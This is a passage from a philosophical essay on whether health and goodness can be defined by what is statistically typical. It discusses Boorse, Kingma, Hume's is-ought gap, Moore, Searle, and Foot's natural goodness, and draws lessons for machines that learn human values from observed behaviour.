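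Atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, remains a difficulty for Boorse's theory. His 2024 paper quotes a pathology textbook that reports early fatty streaks in the aortas of all children over ten, regardless of geography, race, sex or environment. If the streaks appear in every environment, they are hard to blame on any particular one. In a note, Boorse concedes that he can hardly see how a condition affecting most of the species could be a disease on his theory. He suggests that only atherosclerosis that is excessive for a person's age is pathological, but the textbooks he cites call it a disease from the beginning.

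In the same paper he writes that on his theory "nothing species-typical is a disease". He applies this to the Epstein-Barr virus, which about 95% of adults carry, and says its typical effects are normal even though it kills some of the cells it infects. But a virus appears to be an environmental agent, so if it limits any function at all, its effects seem to count as a disease under the 1977 clause. He could reply that the body replaces the lost cells and so loses no ability, but he cannot appeal to how common the virus is, because the clause was meant to cover universal damage.

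Hausman solves the problem by giving up the idea that prevalence always defines health. If people can readily attain the best possible functioning, he counts that level as healthy even if few reach it. By this standard, healthy teeth have no decay. He also judges parts by how they work in what he calls benchmark environments, which are widespread, long-lasting and stable. So scurvy is a disease even in a place where everybody has it because nobody gets vitamin C.

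Thorell develops this into a standard based on what many members of the group could readily have had. A long-term smoker cannot undo the scars on her lungs, but she could easily have avoided them, so the standard for her is unscarred lungs. This handles the polluted city well, provided that clean air was a realistic alternative. If the pollution had been stable and had covered the whole world for a thousand years, clean lungs might no longer be readily attainable. Thorell accepts that convention partly determines how far the alternatives we consider may differ from actual circumstances.

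### Poison, exercise and pregnancy

What an organ should be doing depends on the situation. Thorell describes a dilemma that Kingma drew from this in a 2010 paper, *Paracetamol, Poison, and Polio*. In one example, Carol's digestive system works at full capacity when she relaxes after a meal and is almost dormant when she has fasted or is exercising. All of this is healthy, so a theory based on typical function has to define health by what is typical in each situation.

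Now suppose that Carol eats a meal and swallows a poison that paralyses her digestive system. It is almost dormant again, which is the typical response to this poison. If health means responding to the situation in the typical way, she is healthy. Livers also typically fail after a large overdose of paracetamol, but liver failure is not healthy. Boorse can avoid calling a resting stomach diseased only by allowing for situations, but then it seems that he has to call a poisoned one healthy.

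According to Thorell, Hausman answered in 2011 by separating two questions: whether it is normal to lose an ability in a given situation, and whether it is normal to be without that ability. It is normal for an overdose to destroy a liver's ability to do its work, but it is not normal to have a liver that cannot do its work. Boorse made the same reply in 2014. Thorell represents an organ's abilities as a table of what it would do in every possible situation. If the poison has done lasting damage, part of the table for Carol might look like this:

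| Situation | Healthy digestive system | Carol's after lasting damage |
|---|---|---|
| Resting after a meal | Digests fully | Does almost nothing |
| Fasting | Almost dormant | Almost dormant |
| Exercising | Almost dormant | Almost dormant |

She is diseased because of what the top row describes, even when she is fasting and her digestive system is doing just what a healthy one would. This also fits Boorse's definition, which already referred to an organ's readiness to work on typical occasions.

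Kingma objected in 2016 that this reply implies that healthy pregnancy is pathological. Compared with other women of the same age, pregnant women are less able to run, lift and bend, their joints are easier to injure, and their immune systems are partly suppressed. Doctors regard these changes as normal. Thorell answers that the situation includes facts inside the body, such as the presence of a fetus and the levels of certain hormones. A woman who isn't pregnant would have the same difficulties if she were, so the two women have the same table but are in different rows of it.

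This explains pregnancy, but it weakens the answer about poison. Suppose the poison stops digestion only while it is in Carol's stomach and does no lasting harm. If a fetus can be part of the situation, presumably the poison can be too. Anybody's digestive system would stop in that situation and start again later, so Carol's table is the same as everybody else's and her digestive system is healthy. Some people may accept that, but the medical association's list that Boorse relied on includes asphyxiation, another state in which nothing may be wrong with a body except its present situation. Hausman's distinction works for a liver that an overdose has destroyed. For temporary states, a defender of Boorse still needs a rule for separating what belongs to the organ from what belongs to the situation.

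### Where to draw the line, and by what goals

Boorse says that the line between healthy and diseased functioning is conventional. Some conventions express no value, such as starting the week on Monday, but doctors may have reasons for putting this line where they do. Boorse mentions a textbook that gives 95 as the highest normal diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading), and suggests that this limit may reflect higher rates of illness above it. Studies can measure how much illness there is above 95, but how much extra illness should make a reading abnormal is not a factual question, and counting the people who have that reading will not answer it.

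In a note to the 1977 paper, Boorse considers the suggestion that doctors tolerate more abnormality in some functions than in others because of their values. If somebody could show this, he says, perhaps even health as the absence of disease would be minimally value-laden. But he thinks he could also keep the concept value-free and say that doctors treat some normal conditions for evaluative reasons. With that reply, the concept would explain less about why doctors call a particular reading abnormal.

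Many functions come in degrees, so every theory of dysfunction has to say how little is too little. This difficulty gets its name from Schramme's *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease* (2021). Hausman doubts that it matters much for the science. If one man can walk for miles without pain and another can manage only a couple of blocks, the first man's hip is healthier, wherever anyone draws the line. A line is useful for practical decisions with their own purposes, such as who gets disability payments or who sees well enough to drive.

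But efficiency is not always so easy to compare. Hausman asks how to compare the effects of colour blindness, astigmatism and short sight on how well eyes work. He says aesthetic preferences and judgements about well-being are bound to play some role in deciding which comparisons matter most, though he expects their role as evidence to shrink as physiologists learn more. This is a notable concession from a defender of naturalism, because it means that values enter into comparisons of better and worse functioning before anyone draws a line between healthy and unhealthy.

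Thorell tries to make the comparisons exact. Take a standard member of the patient's reference class, replace one of its abilities with the patient's, and see how this changes its life expectancy. The efficiency of the patient's organ is the new life expectancy divided by the old one. In Thorell's example, a man of 60 called Curt has acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer that stops his bone marrow from making blood cells properly. The standard man of his age has 20 years to live. With Curt's marrow, and without treatment, he would have 0.2 years:

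0.2 ÷ 20 = 0.01

A score of 1 would meet the standard, so Curt's marrow is plainly diseased. This measure has a clear advantage over Boorse's, because Curt's score wouldn't depend on how many other people had leukaemia, as long as the standard stayed the same. But Thorell still needs a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1, and calls its exact position conventional. Another man's defect might give a score of 0.97, which means losing about seven months out of 20 years. Somebody could classify him by picking a round number as the cut-off, but to justify that number they would have to consider whether seven months is a serious loss.

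Thorell measures life expectancy because survival is one of the two goals Boorse chose. Hausman argues that natural selection, not human preference, sets the highest goal of organisms, which is to pass on their genes. Survival and reproduction usually, but not always, serve that goal. A healthy prairie dog endangers itself when it gives a warning call, but the call may save relatives that carry the same genes. A female octopus starves while she tends her eggs, and cutting her optic nerves can lengthen her life. Hausman admits that Boorse's theory does not say what is healthier when survival and reproduction conflict. He would often judge the two separately and give no overall verdict.

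Thorell proposes separate concepts of pathology for survival and reproduction, because Thorell thinks there may be no reasonable, non-arbitrary way to combine the two into a single score. For example, a 23-year-old woman may have a hormonal abnormality that makes her ovulate very rarely but otherwise affects her little. She is worse off than her reference class for reproduction but not for survival. If we apply this proposal to Kingma's example, homosexuality could at most be a pathology of reproduction. The person who asked whether he had a disease would then have to decide how much reproduction matters to the answer.

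Hausman's appeal to selection explains why organisms have the abilities they have, but it less clearly explains why medicine should judge those abilities by the organism's goals. In one of his examples, the blood vessels in a malignant tumour are very efficient at helping the tumour grow, but they shorten the patient's life. Biology can describe both effects equally well. Doctors judge the vessels by their effect on the patient because they are trying to help the patient.

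### Which objections bring in values

Universal diseases and poisoned organs show that Boorse's theory is incomplete. To repair it, he would have to use what is attainable, rather than what is typical, as the standard in some cases, and say more about what counts as a situation. He could do both without deciding whether tooth decay or a paralysed stomach is bad, though he would need some conventions about which alternatives are realistic. But health would then no longer depend only on what is typical.

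The need for a cut-off is weaker evidence that judgements of health depend on values than it first appears. For a disease like Curt's, any reasonable cut-off gives the same answer. In borderline cases, people may draw the line arbitrarily or for a purpose, and only a choice made for a purpose brings in values. Boorse can usually say that this purpose belongs to a later decision about treatment or payment. He can also treat survival and reproduction as the goals of normal function without bringing in values, as long as he is only describing what physiologists study, because the description need not include their reasons for studying those goals. Values are harder to leave out when survival and reproduction conflict and somebody wants one answer about who is healthier.

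Kingma's objection about reference classes is the most fundamental, but it does not show that every choice of class depends on a value judgement. There are good factual reasons to compare women with other women and not to treat heavy drinkers as a separate class. We lack such reasons for contested conditions, where medical usage is divided or has changed.

Boorse's answer about those conditions depends on the purpose of his definition. Schwartz (2014), in *Reframing the Disease Debate and Defending the Biostatistical Theory*, notes that philosophers often present their definitions of disease as conceptual analysis, which tries to identify what a concept means or how it properly applies. If Boorse is only reporting how pathologists use the word "disease", facts about their usage can show that his reference classes are the right ones. But he also tells psychiatrists that they use the word wrongly.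 To persuade them, he needs a reason other than usage to prefer his reference classes. Statistics about typical functioning cannot provide that reason, because someone has to choose the classes before anyone can compile the statistics.

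## Can a fact about what is normal show that something is good?

Even if we settled every dispute about reference classes and cut-offs and knew exactly which human traits and choices are typical, Boorse would not conclude that any of them is good. Many philosophers agree with him that there is an is–ought gap, meaning that no normative conclusion follows from purely factual premises. Some of them intend this as a claim about logic and others as a claim about what the word "good" means, and an argument for one claim may not support the other. It is also unclear whether either gap matters to a machine that works only with probabilities.

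### What logic rules out

Discussions of this question usually start with a paragraph in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume complains that writers on morality begin with facts about God or human affairs and then move, without saying so, to claims about what people ought to do. He cannot see how anyone could deduce these claims from those facts.

Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, reads Hume's claim about "is" and "ought" as a narrow point about deduction. Hume was probably thinking of syllogisms, and the conclusion of a valid syllogism contains only terms that appear in its premises. The argument "Staying in the default pension plan is common, so workers ought to stay in it" is therefore invalid, because "ought" appears only in the conclusion. Adding the premise that workers ought to do whatever is common makes the argument valid, but this bridge premise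 is itself normative.

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior, a New Zealander, pointed out that modern logic allows valid arguments that break Hume's rule. One of them happens to start from a fact about what is common:

- Drinking tea is common among the English.
- Therefore, either drinking tea is common among the English or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The conclusion follows because "either A or B" is true whenever A is true. A defender of Hume might say that such a mixed sentence isn't really normative. Prior then has another argument ready:

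- Drinking tea is not common among the English.
- Either drinking tea is common among the English or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, and its conclusion is certainly normative. If the either-or sentence is not normative, this argument gets an "ought" from purely factual premises. If the sentence is normative, the earlier argument already did so. Prior had defended Hume's principle in a 1949 book, but he now gave it up.

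Pigden suspects that the tea-drinking arguments rely on a trick. In the argument with one premise, we can replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" and the argument is still valid, so its validity doesn't depend on the moral phrase. The validity of the argument with two premises does depend on the phrase, but the phrase is already in the premises. Pigden proves a general version of this point, at least for the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". If a predicate appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other predicate of the same grammatical type, and the argument will remain valid.

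To prove this, suppose that replacing "good" with "purple" in the conclusion turned a valid argument into an invalid one. Then in some possible situation the premises would be true and the conclusion about purple things false. Since the premises don't contain the word "good", we could reinterpret "good" to mean purple without changing what the premises mean. The original argument would then have true premises and a false conclusion. But a logically valid argument can't have true premises and a false conclusion, whatever its non-logical words mean, so the original argument was not valid, contrary to our assumption.

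So if logic alone let us infer "staying in the plan is good" from "staying in the plan is common", it would also let us infer "staying in the plan is bad".

Pigden's proof treats "ought" as an ordinary word, but many logicians treat it as a logical expression, like "not", with its own laws. Gerhard Schurz proved a version of Hume's principle for logics of that kind, and Pigden illustrates what it implies in *Hume on Is and Ought*. Anyone who could derive from plain facts a conclusion containing "we ought to smite the godless" could derive a parallel one containing "we ought to smite the godly". Schurz's proof applies only if the logic itself contains no principle linking what ought to be with what is.

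Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) sets Hume's principle beside others that hardly anyone disputes, such as that we cannot deduce claims about everything from claims about particular things, or claims about the future from claims about the past. Pigden (2025), reviewing the book, illustrates the idea with the Cambridge spies. "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" stays true however many other spies we add to the story. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true if the story has only those two, but becomes false when we add Blunt and Cairncross, who did not flee there. The claim about two spies does not rule out such additions, so it cannot entail the claim about all the spies.

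For "ought", Russell varies which worlds count as ideal. A world is a complete way things might go, and an ideal world is one in which everything is as it should be. Logicians often represent what ought to be with a set of ideal worlds, so "People ought to save" is true if people save in all of them. If the facts stay the same but different worlds count as ideal, tea-drinking remains common in England, but "People ought to save" may become false. Russell calls a sentence normative if such a change can make it false, and descriptive otherwise.

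Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* gives the general theorem behind all these barriers. Applied to "ought", the theorem is that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if, given the premises, the conclusion stays true whichever worlds are ideal. This is because changing which worlds are ideal doesn't affect whether descriptive premises are true. If the premises are true in some situation, and a different choice of ideal worlds would make the conclusion false, then that choice gives true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises do not entail the conclusion.

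Prior's examples are no longer counterexamples. The argument with one premise falls under the exception because, if tea-drinking is common, its either-or conclusion is true whatever is ideal. In the other argument, the two premises can both be true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot, so together they are not descriptive.

The exception also allows a more serious kind of argument. Many philosophers think that "ought" implies "can". If a worker cannot save a fifth of her pay, they say, it is not the case that she ought to, so a fact seems to settle something normative. Russell's theorem allows this. Pigden denies that logic guarantees the principle. Luther held that God's foreknowledge makes every human act necessary and that God still forbids some of them, and he may have been wrong about this without contradicting himself. Even if the principle holds, it doesn't help someone who starts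 from what is typical, because the fact that most workers stay in a plan doesn't show that any of them is unable to leave.

The proofs of Hume's principle don't show that there are no facts about value, though people sometimes take the principle that way. Pigden points out that nobody infers from the gap between past and future that there are no facts about the future. Facts about human beings might determine what is good, as long as the principle connecting the two is not a law of logic. Maguire argues in *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics* that the focus on logic is therefore a mistake. He thinks philosophers of ethics really care about whether ethical facts hold entirely because of non-ethical ones, a question that Russell's theorem leaves open.

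### Could "good" mean "typical"?

Some conclusions follow from the meanings of words even though they don't follow by logic alone. Pigden compares "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" with "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers". The two arguments have the same logical form, but only the first works, because of what "bachelor" means. We can make it logically valid by adding the premise that no bachelor has a wife. Similarly, if "good" meant "typical", we could add that definition to statistics about what is typical and derive conclusions about what is good.

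The best-known argument against such definitions is the open question argument, from the first chapter of G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore observes that whatever definition of "good" anyone proposes, we can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. His own example is the definition of the good as what we desire to desire. That is a much better candidate than "typical", and it might attract somebody who wants a machine to learn the wants people endorse as well as the ones they act on. Yet when we ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing, we seem to be asking something new, not just asking about a longer chain of desires.

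"Typical" fails the same test more plainly. A British worker who knows that 8% is a typical pension contribution can still wonder whether it is a good one, and the Second Pensions Commission wrote a report about that question. If "good" meant "typical", she would only be wondering whether a typical contribution is typical.

Moore discusses a similar case in his next chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*. Some people hoped to base ethics on science by arguing that nature decides what health is and that health is obviously good. Moore answers that science can only define health as the normal state of an organism, and that it is not obvious that the normal is good. He asks whether the excellence of Socrates or Shakespeare was normal. He does not deny that health is good, but he suspects that people who find this obvious use "healthy" to mean "good" at one moment and "normal" at the next. He complains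 that in recent books, some writers argued that genius is abnormal and so diseased, and used this to suggest that nobody should encourage it.

Boorse could accept nearly all of this, since he also separates health from goodness. He would object to one step that Moore allows, from "abnormal" to "diseased", because he does not count unusually good functioning as disease. Socrates and Shakespeare are counterexamples to the view that only the typical is good, but not to the view that whatever is typical is good, which allows that rare things may be good too. Tooth decay is a counterexample to the second view because it is both typical and bad.

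The standard reply to Moore is that two words can refer to the same property even if they differ in meaning. For centuries people used the word "water" competently without knowing that water is H2O, and they could sensibly have asked whether it was, even though it was. Moore missed this possibility because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes, he did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property, or assumed that what is true of one is true of the other. The open question shows at most that "good" and "typical" aren't synonyms. Pigden accepts this reply and thinks goodness could still be some natural property.

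But the reply gives little support to the view that goodness is typicality. If two words name one property, they apply to exactly the same things, and tooth decay is typical without being good. Someone might propose a better candidate, as Philippa Foot did when she appealed to what a living thing of a certain kind needs. They would have to test it against judgements about which things are good, just as chemists had to start with samples of water. If they found the right property, the statement that goodness is that property would be a bridge premise. Pigden counts such statements among the moral premises of an argument, so they are no exception to Hume's principle.

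### Promises and duels

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, thought he could get from facts to an "ought" without any trick sentences. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has put himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
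5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle adds premises to connect the steps, and says that none of them has to be evaluative. Some describe English usage, such as the premise that anyone who says these words in suitable conditions has made a promise. Others are empirical, such as the premise that Jones was speaking seriously and wasn't drugged or acting in a play. He regards others as true by definition, including the premise that to promise is to put oneself under an obligation. He also needs the condition that other things are equal, since an obligation can lapse or be overridden by a more pressing one.

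James and Judith Thomson objected that this last condition is itself a value judgement, because we can't say that nothing outweighs Jones's promise without weighing it against other considerations. Searle had an answer ready. He moved the condition into the conclusion, which became "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden agrees that the qualified conclusion is still a real moral claim, so the objection doesn't defeat Searle.

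He thinks an objection by the philosopher R. M. Hare is stronger. If it were true by definition that people ought to keep their promises, other things being equal, then anyone who denied it would have misunderstood the words. William Godwin denied it in 1793. He held that what we promise to do is nearly always already right or already wrong, so the promise adds nothing. His view was eccentric, but he understood what a promise is. He didn't accept the rules of promising as a guide to what he should do.

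The point is easier to see with rules that most of us reject. When the Duke of Wellington was prime minister, Lord Winchilsea publicly accused him of plotting to bring Catholicism into Britain, and the duke challenged him to a duel. The code of the time required a gentleman in Winchilsea's position to fight or apologise. Pigden constructs an argument with the same steps as Searle's, starting from the words of the challenge and concluding that Winchilsea ought to fight or apologise. But many people at the time understood the word "challenge" and still thought duelling barbaric. The facts imply only that the rules of duelling required Winchilsea to fight or apologise. Likewise, the facts about Jones imply only that the rules of promising require him to pay. To conclude that he morally ought to pay, we need the further premise that people morally ought to follow those rules.

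Searle has two replies. First, he says that the question whether one ought to keep promises can be asked from outside the institution of promising or within it, and that within it the question is as empty as whether triangles have three sides. That seems right, but he thereby concedes that someone can ask it from outside and answer no. Second, he argues that people have only those obligations they have in some sense agreed to, as Jones did and Winchilsea did not. Pigden replies that people throughout history have believed themselves bound by duties they never agreed to, such as duties to parents and kings. Agreement would not be enough either. If Winchilsea had sworn as a young man to observe the code of duelling, it would still be doubtful that he ought to shoot at the prime minister.

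Searle discusses another objection that bears more directly on value learning. An anthropologist studying English speakers could go through all five steps without evaluating anything. She would report that Jones did what these people call promising, and that according to them he ought to pay. Searle calls this irrelevant, because he means his own sentences literally and she is only reporting other people's. But a machine that learns by watching people is in the anthropologist's position. It may learn what people think Jones ought to do, but to act on that it also needs the premise that it should go by what they think.

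Even if Searle's derivation worked, it would not show how to infer what is good from what is typical. He never mentions how many people keep their promises. By Searle's argument, Jones would still be obligated to pay even if most people broke their promises, because the obligation comes from a rule and from what Jones said.

### When a learner deals in probabilities

A value learner of the kind Dewey proposed updates probabilities instead of deducing its conclusions. Forecasters can't deduce tomorrow's weather from past weather, but they can still predict it fairly well. Perhaps a machine could similarly treat the fact that something is common as evidence, though not proof, that it is good.

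Let G be the hypothesis that a default contribution rate is good for most of the workers who have it, and let C be the observation that most of them keep it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of G after the machine has observed C:

P(G | C) = [P(C | G) × P(G)] ÷ [P(C | G) × P(G) + P(C | not G) × P(not G)]

P(G) is the probability the machine gave to the hypothesis beforehand. P(C | G) is the probability that most workers would keep the rate if it were good for them, and P(C | not G) is the probability that they would keep it if it were not. If the machine starts undecided, with P(G) at 0.5, the result depends only on the other two probabilities, which statisticians call likelihoods.

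One designer assumes that workers look after their own interests. They will probably keep a good rate, with a probability of 0.9, and will probably change a bad one, so that the probability of their keeping it is only 0.3. For her machine:

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

Another designer thinks that when a default is bad, it is usually because it is too low. A low rate takes little out of anyone's pay, so hardly anybody bothers to change it. A rate high enough to be good is painful, and more people cut it. He puts the probability that workers keep the rate at 0.6 if it is good and 0.9 if it is not:

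(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40

The same observation raised one machine's probability that the rate is good and lowered the other's. A designer who thinks workers keep whatever rate they get would use 0.9 for both likelihoods, and her machine's probability would stay at 0.5.

| Assumption about workers | P(C given G) | P(C given not G) | Probability of G after observing C |
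|---|---|---|---|
| They keep what is good for them | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| They keep what costs them little now | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| They keep whatever they are given | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

These numbers are invented, but the assumptions are plausible. At the American company that raised its default from 3% to 6%, the most common contribution rose with the default, which suggests that the last assumption has a good deal of truth in it.

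The likelihoods are the bridge premise in numerical form. Like "workers ought to do whatever is common", they connect what workers do with a claim about what is good, but they allow for degrees and can be quite reasonable. The first designer's assumption seems safe for choices whose results people notice at once, such as which shoes to wear. It is less safe for pensions, where the results arrive decades later.

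More data of the same kind won't settle the disagreement. Suppose ten companies use this rate, most workers at each company keep it, and the machines treat the ten observations as independent. The first designer's machine triples its odds in favour of G each time and ends up at 59,049 to 1. The second designer's machine cuts its odds by a third each time and ends up with a probability of G below 2%. The machines move further apart because their designers disagree about what the evidence indicates. If they differed only in their starting values of P(G), more evidence would usually bring them closer together.

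To learn the likelihoods too, a machine would have to count how often workers keep good rates and how often they keep bad ones, which requires first sorting rates into good and bad. A designer could define a good rate as one that gives a typical earner two-thirds of her former pay in retirement. The rest would be measurement, but the definition would be the bridge premise. The designer could instead have the machine give equal weight to the first two assumptions in the table. The average likelihoods would then be 0.75 and 0.6, and the probability of G would rise slightly, to 0.56, but that result depends on the equal weights, which the designer also had to choose.

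Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, proposes a way to reach moral conclusions by induction without assuming any moral claim. The method is to identify the psychological processes that produce people's moral beliefs, measure how reliable each process is, and adjust the probability of each belief accordingly. A process's reliability can be measured by checking the non-moral beliefs it produces or by counting how often its moral beliefs contradict one another. For example, a man who knows that wishful thinking has misled him about sport, investments and love has reason to distrust it when it leads him to believe that a future society will revive his frozen head. Similarly, before anyone could check the moons of Jupiter by other means, Galileo had reason to trust what his telescope showed of them because telescopes worked on distant things on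 earth.

The test for contradictions is convincing and assumes very little. If a process leads half of us to believe that something is wrong and the other half to believe that it isn't, at least half of those beliefs are false. But this test can only expose unreliable processes. To raise the probability of a moral belief, Sinhababu has to assume that a process that is reliable on non-moral matters is also reliable on moral ones. He regards this as ordinary induction, since the process works the same way whatever the belief is about. A sceptic could answer that we knew there was something in the sky for a telescope to detect, but that it is disputed whether our moral beliefs detect anything. So this method also needs a premise linking evidence to value, though a more modest one than the designers' likelihoods. It also starts from what people believe to be good, not from what they commonly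 do. Someone applying it to the American survey would start with the 68% of employees who felt they were saving too little, and ask how they had come to think so.

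## Does biological function or human nature give a standard that frequency does not?

Most adults have some tooth decay, but their teeth are still for chewing. Many philosophers have hoped to base a standard on what a part is for, or on what kind of creature has it, because such a standard need not depend on how many individuals meet it. In late 2025 a writer on the online forum LessWrong proposed such a standard for AI by defining human values as products of evolution.

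### What sperm are for

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but pumping is their function because it explains why animals have hearts. Boorse gave a counterexample in which a laboratory hose springs a leak and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak remains because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its function.

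Later philosophers, among them Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, avoided such cases by requiring a particular kind of history. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander (1991) defends the view that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In a longer definition that Buller quotes, she says that items of the same type did something in the organism's ancestors that helped the ancestors' genes to spread, and so selection favoured the genes that produce such items. The leak in the hose has no ancestors, so it has no function of this kind. García-Valdecasas and Deacon criticise the theory in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, but they describe it as the most widely accepted theory that defines a function by its history.

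Millikan's best-known example is sperm. A man releases many millions at a time, and usually at most one fertilises an egg. Fertilising eggs is still their function, because every man descends from the sperm that did it. Most of the others fail because they never get the chance, not because they are defective. But if a part can have a function it rarely performs, it may also be broken in most of the population, or in all of it.

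This solves the problem of the polluted city, where damaged lungs counted as healthy because they were common. Lungs are for taking up oxygen because that is what they did in past generations, and dirty air doesn't change that. Griffiths and Matthewson argue in *Evolution, dysfunction and disease* that the theory also answers Kingma's question about reference classes. The groups that matter are the lineages biologists use to explain why a trait is common, and biologists can identify those without first deciding who is ill.

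The selection that matters is fairly recent. Northern Europeans' pale skin helps them make vitamin D in weak sunlight, and selection still favours it for that. But selection can change direction, and no date marks the end of a function. Pale moths were well hidden on clean tree bark until soot blackened the trees and dark moths did better. Boorse asks how long the trees must stay black before camouflage is no longer the function of pale wings. Griffiths and Matthewson answer that the boundary is vague, as boundaries in biology often are. They also admit that philosophers who share their view have neglected the question of how badly a heart must pump before it counts as dysfunctional. The theory therefore replaces Boorse's reference classes with something better but does not yet supply a cut-off.

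### Dysfunction and harm

A trait can do what natural selection favoured it for without making anybody better off. Jerome Wakefield allows for this by defining a disorder as a harmful dysfunction, in which some internal mechanism fails to do what selection shaped it to do and the failure harms the person by the standards of their society. Wakefield (2014) agrees with Boorse that a disorder requires a dysfunction, and that whether there is one is a purely factual question. He wants this factual condition partly so that psychiatrists can tell disorders from normal suffering. Grief can be terrible, but if it is a normal response to a death, no mechanism in the mourner has failed. The harm condition excludes harmless dysfunctions, such as fused toes that never trouble the man who has them.

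Wakefield's value condition can stop a harmless dysfunction from counting as a disorder, but it has no effect on a mechanism that works properly and does harm. The philosopher Tim Lewens imagines that rape turns out to be an evolved response to low status in men. Low-status men who did not rape would then be dysfunctional, which he thinks absurd. Griffiths and Matthewson reply that if biologists established that all men had such a mechanism, calling its absence a dysfunction would not be absurd, and rape would still be deplorable.

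That is a good defence of a theory of dysfunction, but it relies on a moral judgement that the theory doesn't supply. A machine that took its aims from the evolved functions of human motives would have no reason to leave this one out.

The theory also gives less guidance when the things people want are new. Kingma objects that reading is probably too recent for selection to have favoured it, so an inability to learn to read would not be a dysfunction. Wakefield answers that some older mechanism must have failed in people who have every chance to learn and can't. This is plausible for reading, but it doesn't help with a worker who wants a smaller pension than she will need, because her mind may be working just as her ancestors' minds did.

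### Wolves hunt in packs

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson look for a standard in the way people describe living things. The narrator of a nature film says that the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs in spring, but doesn't mean that every female bobcat does, since some die young. Eckert (2025) repeats Elizabeth Anscombe's example that human beings have 32 teeth. Many people have fewer because of age, accidents or genes, but the sentence still describes how human beings develop.

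Thompson has an argument that such sentences don't mean "most" either. If wolves hunt in packs and wolves have 42 teeth, then wolves hunt in packs and have 42 teeth. Claims about most wolves don't combine in this way. Suppose that each of thirty features belongs to 95% of wolves, and that having one feature makes a wolf no more or less likely to have another. The share of wolves with all thirty is:

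0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

Each feature is found in most wolves, but only about one wolf in five has them all. With enough features, the combined description would fit no wolf that ever lived, yet Thompson holds that it could still be true of wolves. Boorse's textbook frog is an average, but Thompson does not read "wolves hunt in packs" as a report of an average.

Foot turns these descriptions into evaluations by asking what a feature does in the life of the species. Levy (2009) explains that a slow deer is defective because deer escape by running, even on a day when a swift deer runs into a trap. A wolf that eats without joining the hunt is defective too, even if it never suffers for it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, nothing is wrong with a blue tit that lacks the blue patch on its head, because it can live a blue tit's life without one.

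Foot's working title for her book *Natural Goodness* was *The Grammar of Goodness*. In *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, Lott (2018) explains that Foot used "grammar" to mean the logical connections among judgements of a certain class. Foot argued that judgements about human character have the same grammar as judgements about deer, and that vice is a defect of the will.

By this standard, what is typical can be bad. In earlier work, Foot held that virtues correct bad tendencies that people generally have. She thought courage is a virtue because people are prone to too much fear, and justice is one because they care less about other people's rights than about their own. If she was right, a machine that inferred the right amount of courage from typical behaviour would set it too low.

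### Shirkers, life forms and a wolf that can reason

Foot's standard depends on which descriptions of a species are true, and evolution can make that hard to say. Moral Apologetics' summary of John Hare's *God's Command* reports his objection that no particular share of free-riding wolves is the good one for the species. A small model shows how this could happen. Let p be the share of wolves that shirk the hunt. Suppose that a shirker leaves 6 − 10p surviving pups on average and a hunter leaves 5 − 5p. When nobody shirks, the first shirker leaves 6 pups to a hunter's 5, so shirking spreads. When half the wolves shirk, a shirker leaves 1 and a hunter 2.5, so it declines. The population settles where the two are equal:

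6 − 10p = 5 − 5p, so p = 0.2

One wolf in five then shirks, generation after generation, and shirkers leave as many descendants as hunters. The numbers are invented, but selection can maintain a mixture in this way, and it gives no reason to call either kind of wolf defective. Foot could answer that shirkers need hunters but not the other way round. But ticks also depend on animals that don't need them, and nobody thinks this makes a tick defective.

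Hare adds that Foot's sentences suit the old belief that each species has a fixed essence. Modern biologists usually treat a species as a varying population with a history. Thompson's strong reply is that nobody can describe an organism without some idea of its form of life. When an amoeba's chromosomes double and separate, the amoeba is reproducing, but the same process in a human cell is part of somebody's growth. An observer can't see this difference by looking more closely at the cells, and has to know what kind of creature they belong to.

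This shows that biologists need some conception of a life form, but it doesn't show which conception is correct. Lewens asks what makes one description of a life form true and a competing one false. "Human beings keep their promises" and "human beings break promises when it suits them" both fit much human behaviour. Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, argues against an "exaggerated empiricism" about how we know our own form, and Eckert reports Anscombe's similar view that nobody needs sociology to understand what it means to keep a promise. If Thompson and Anscombe are right, human beings do not learn what a good human life involves by watching people, and a machine that only watches will need another way to find out.

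A further question is why anybody should live up to the description. The philosopher John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason. It understands that wolves need to hunt together, but asks why it should join in when it could wait to be fed. Foot accepts that reason brings a "sea change", because other animals pursue the good things they see, while human beings pursue what they see as good. Her answer, as the encyclopedia presents it, is that human nature helps to determine what counts as reasoning well, though it doesn't directly prescribe what to do, so anybody who ignores what human beings need isn't reasoning well. This rules out treating human needs as irrelevant, but a person can admit that other people have needs and still ask how much they should weigh against his own. A description of how human beings live doesn't answer that question.

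### A goat on two legs

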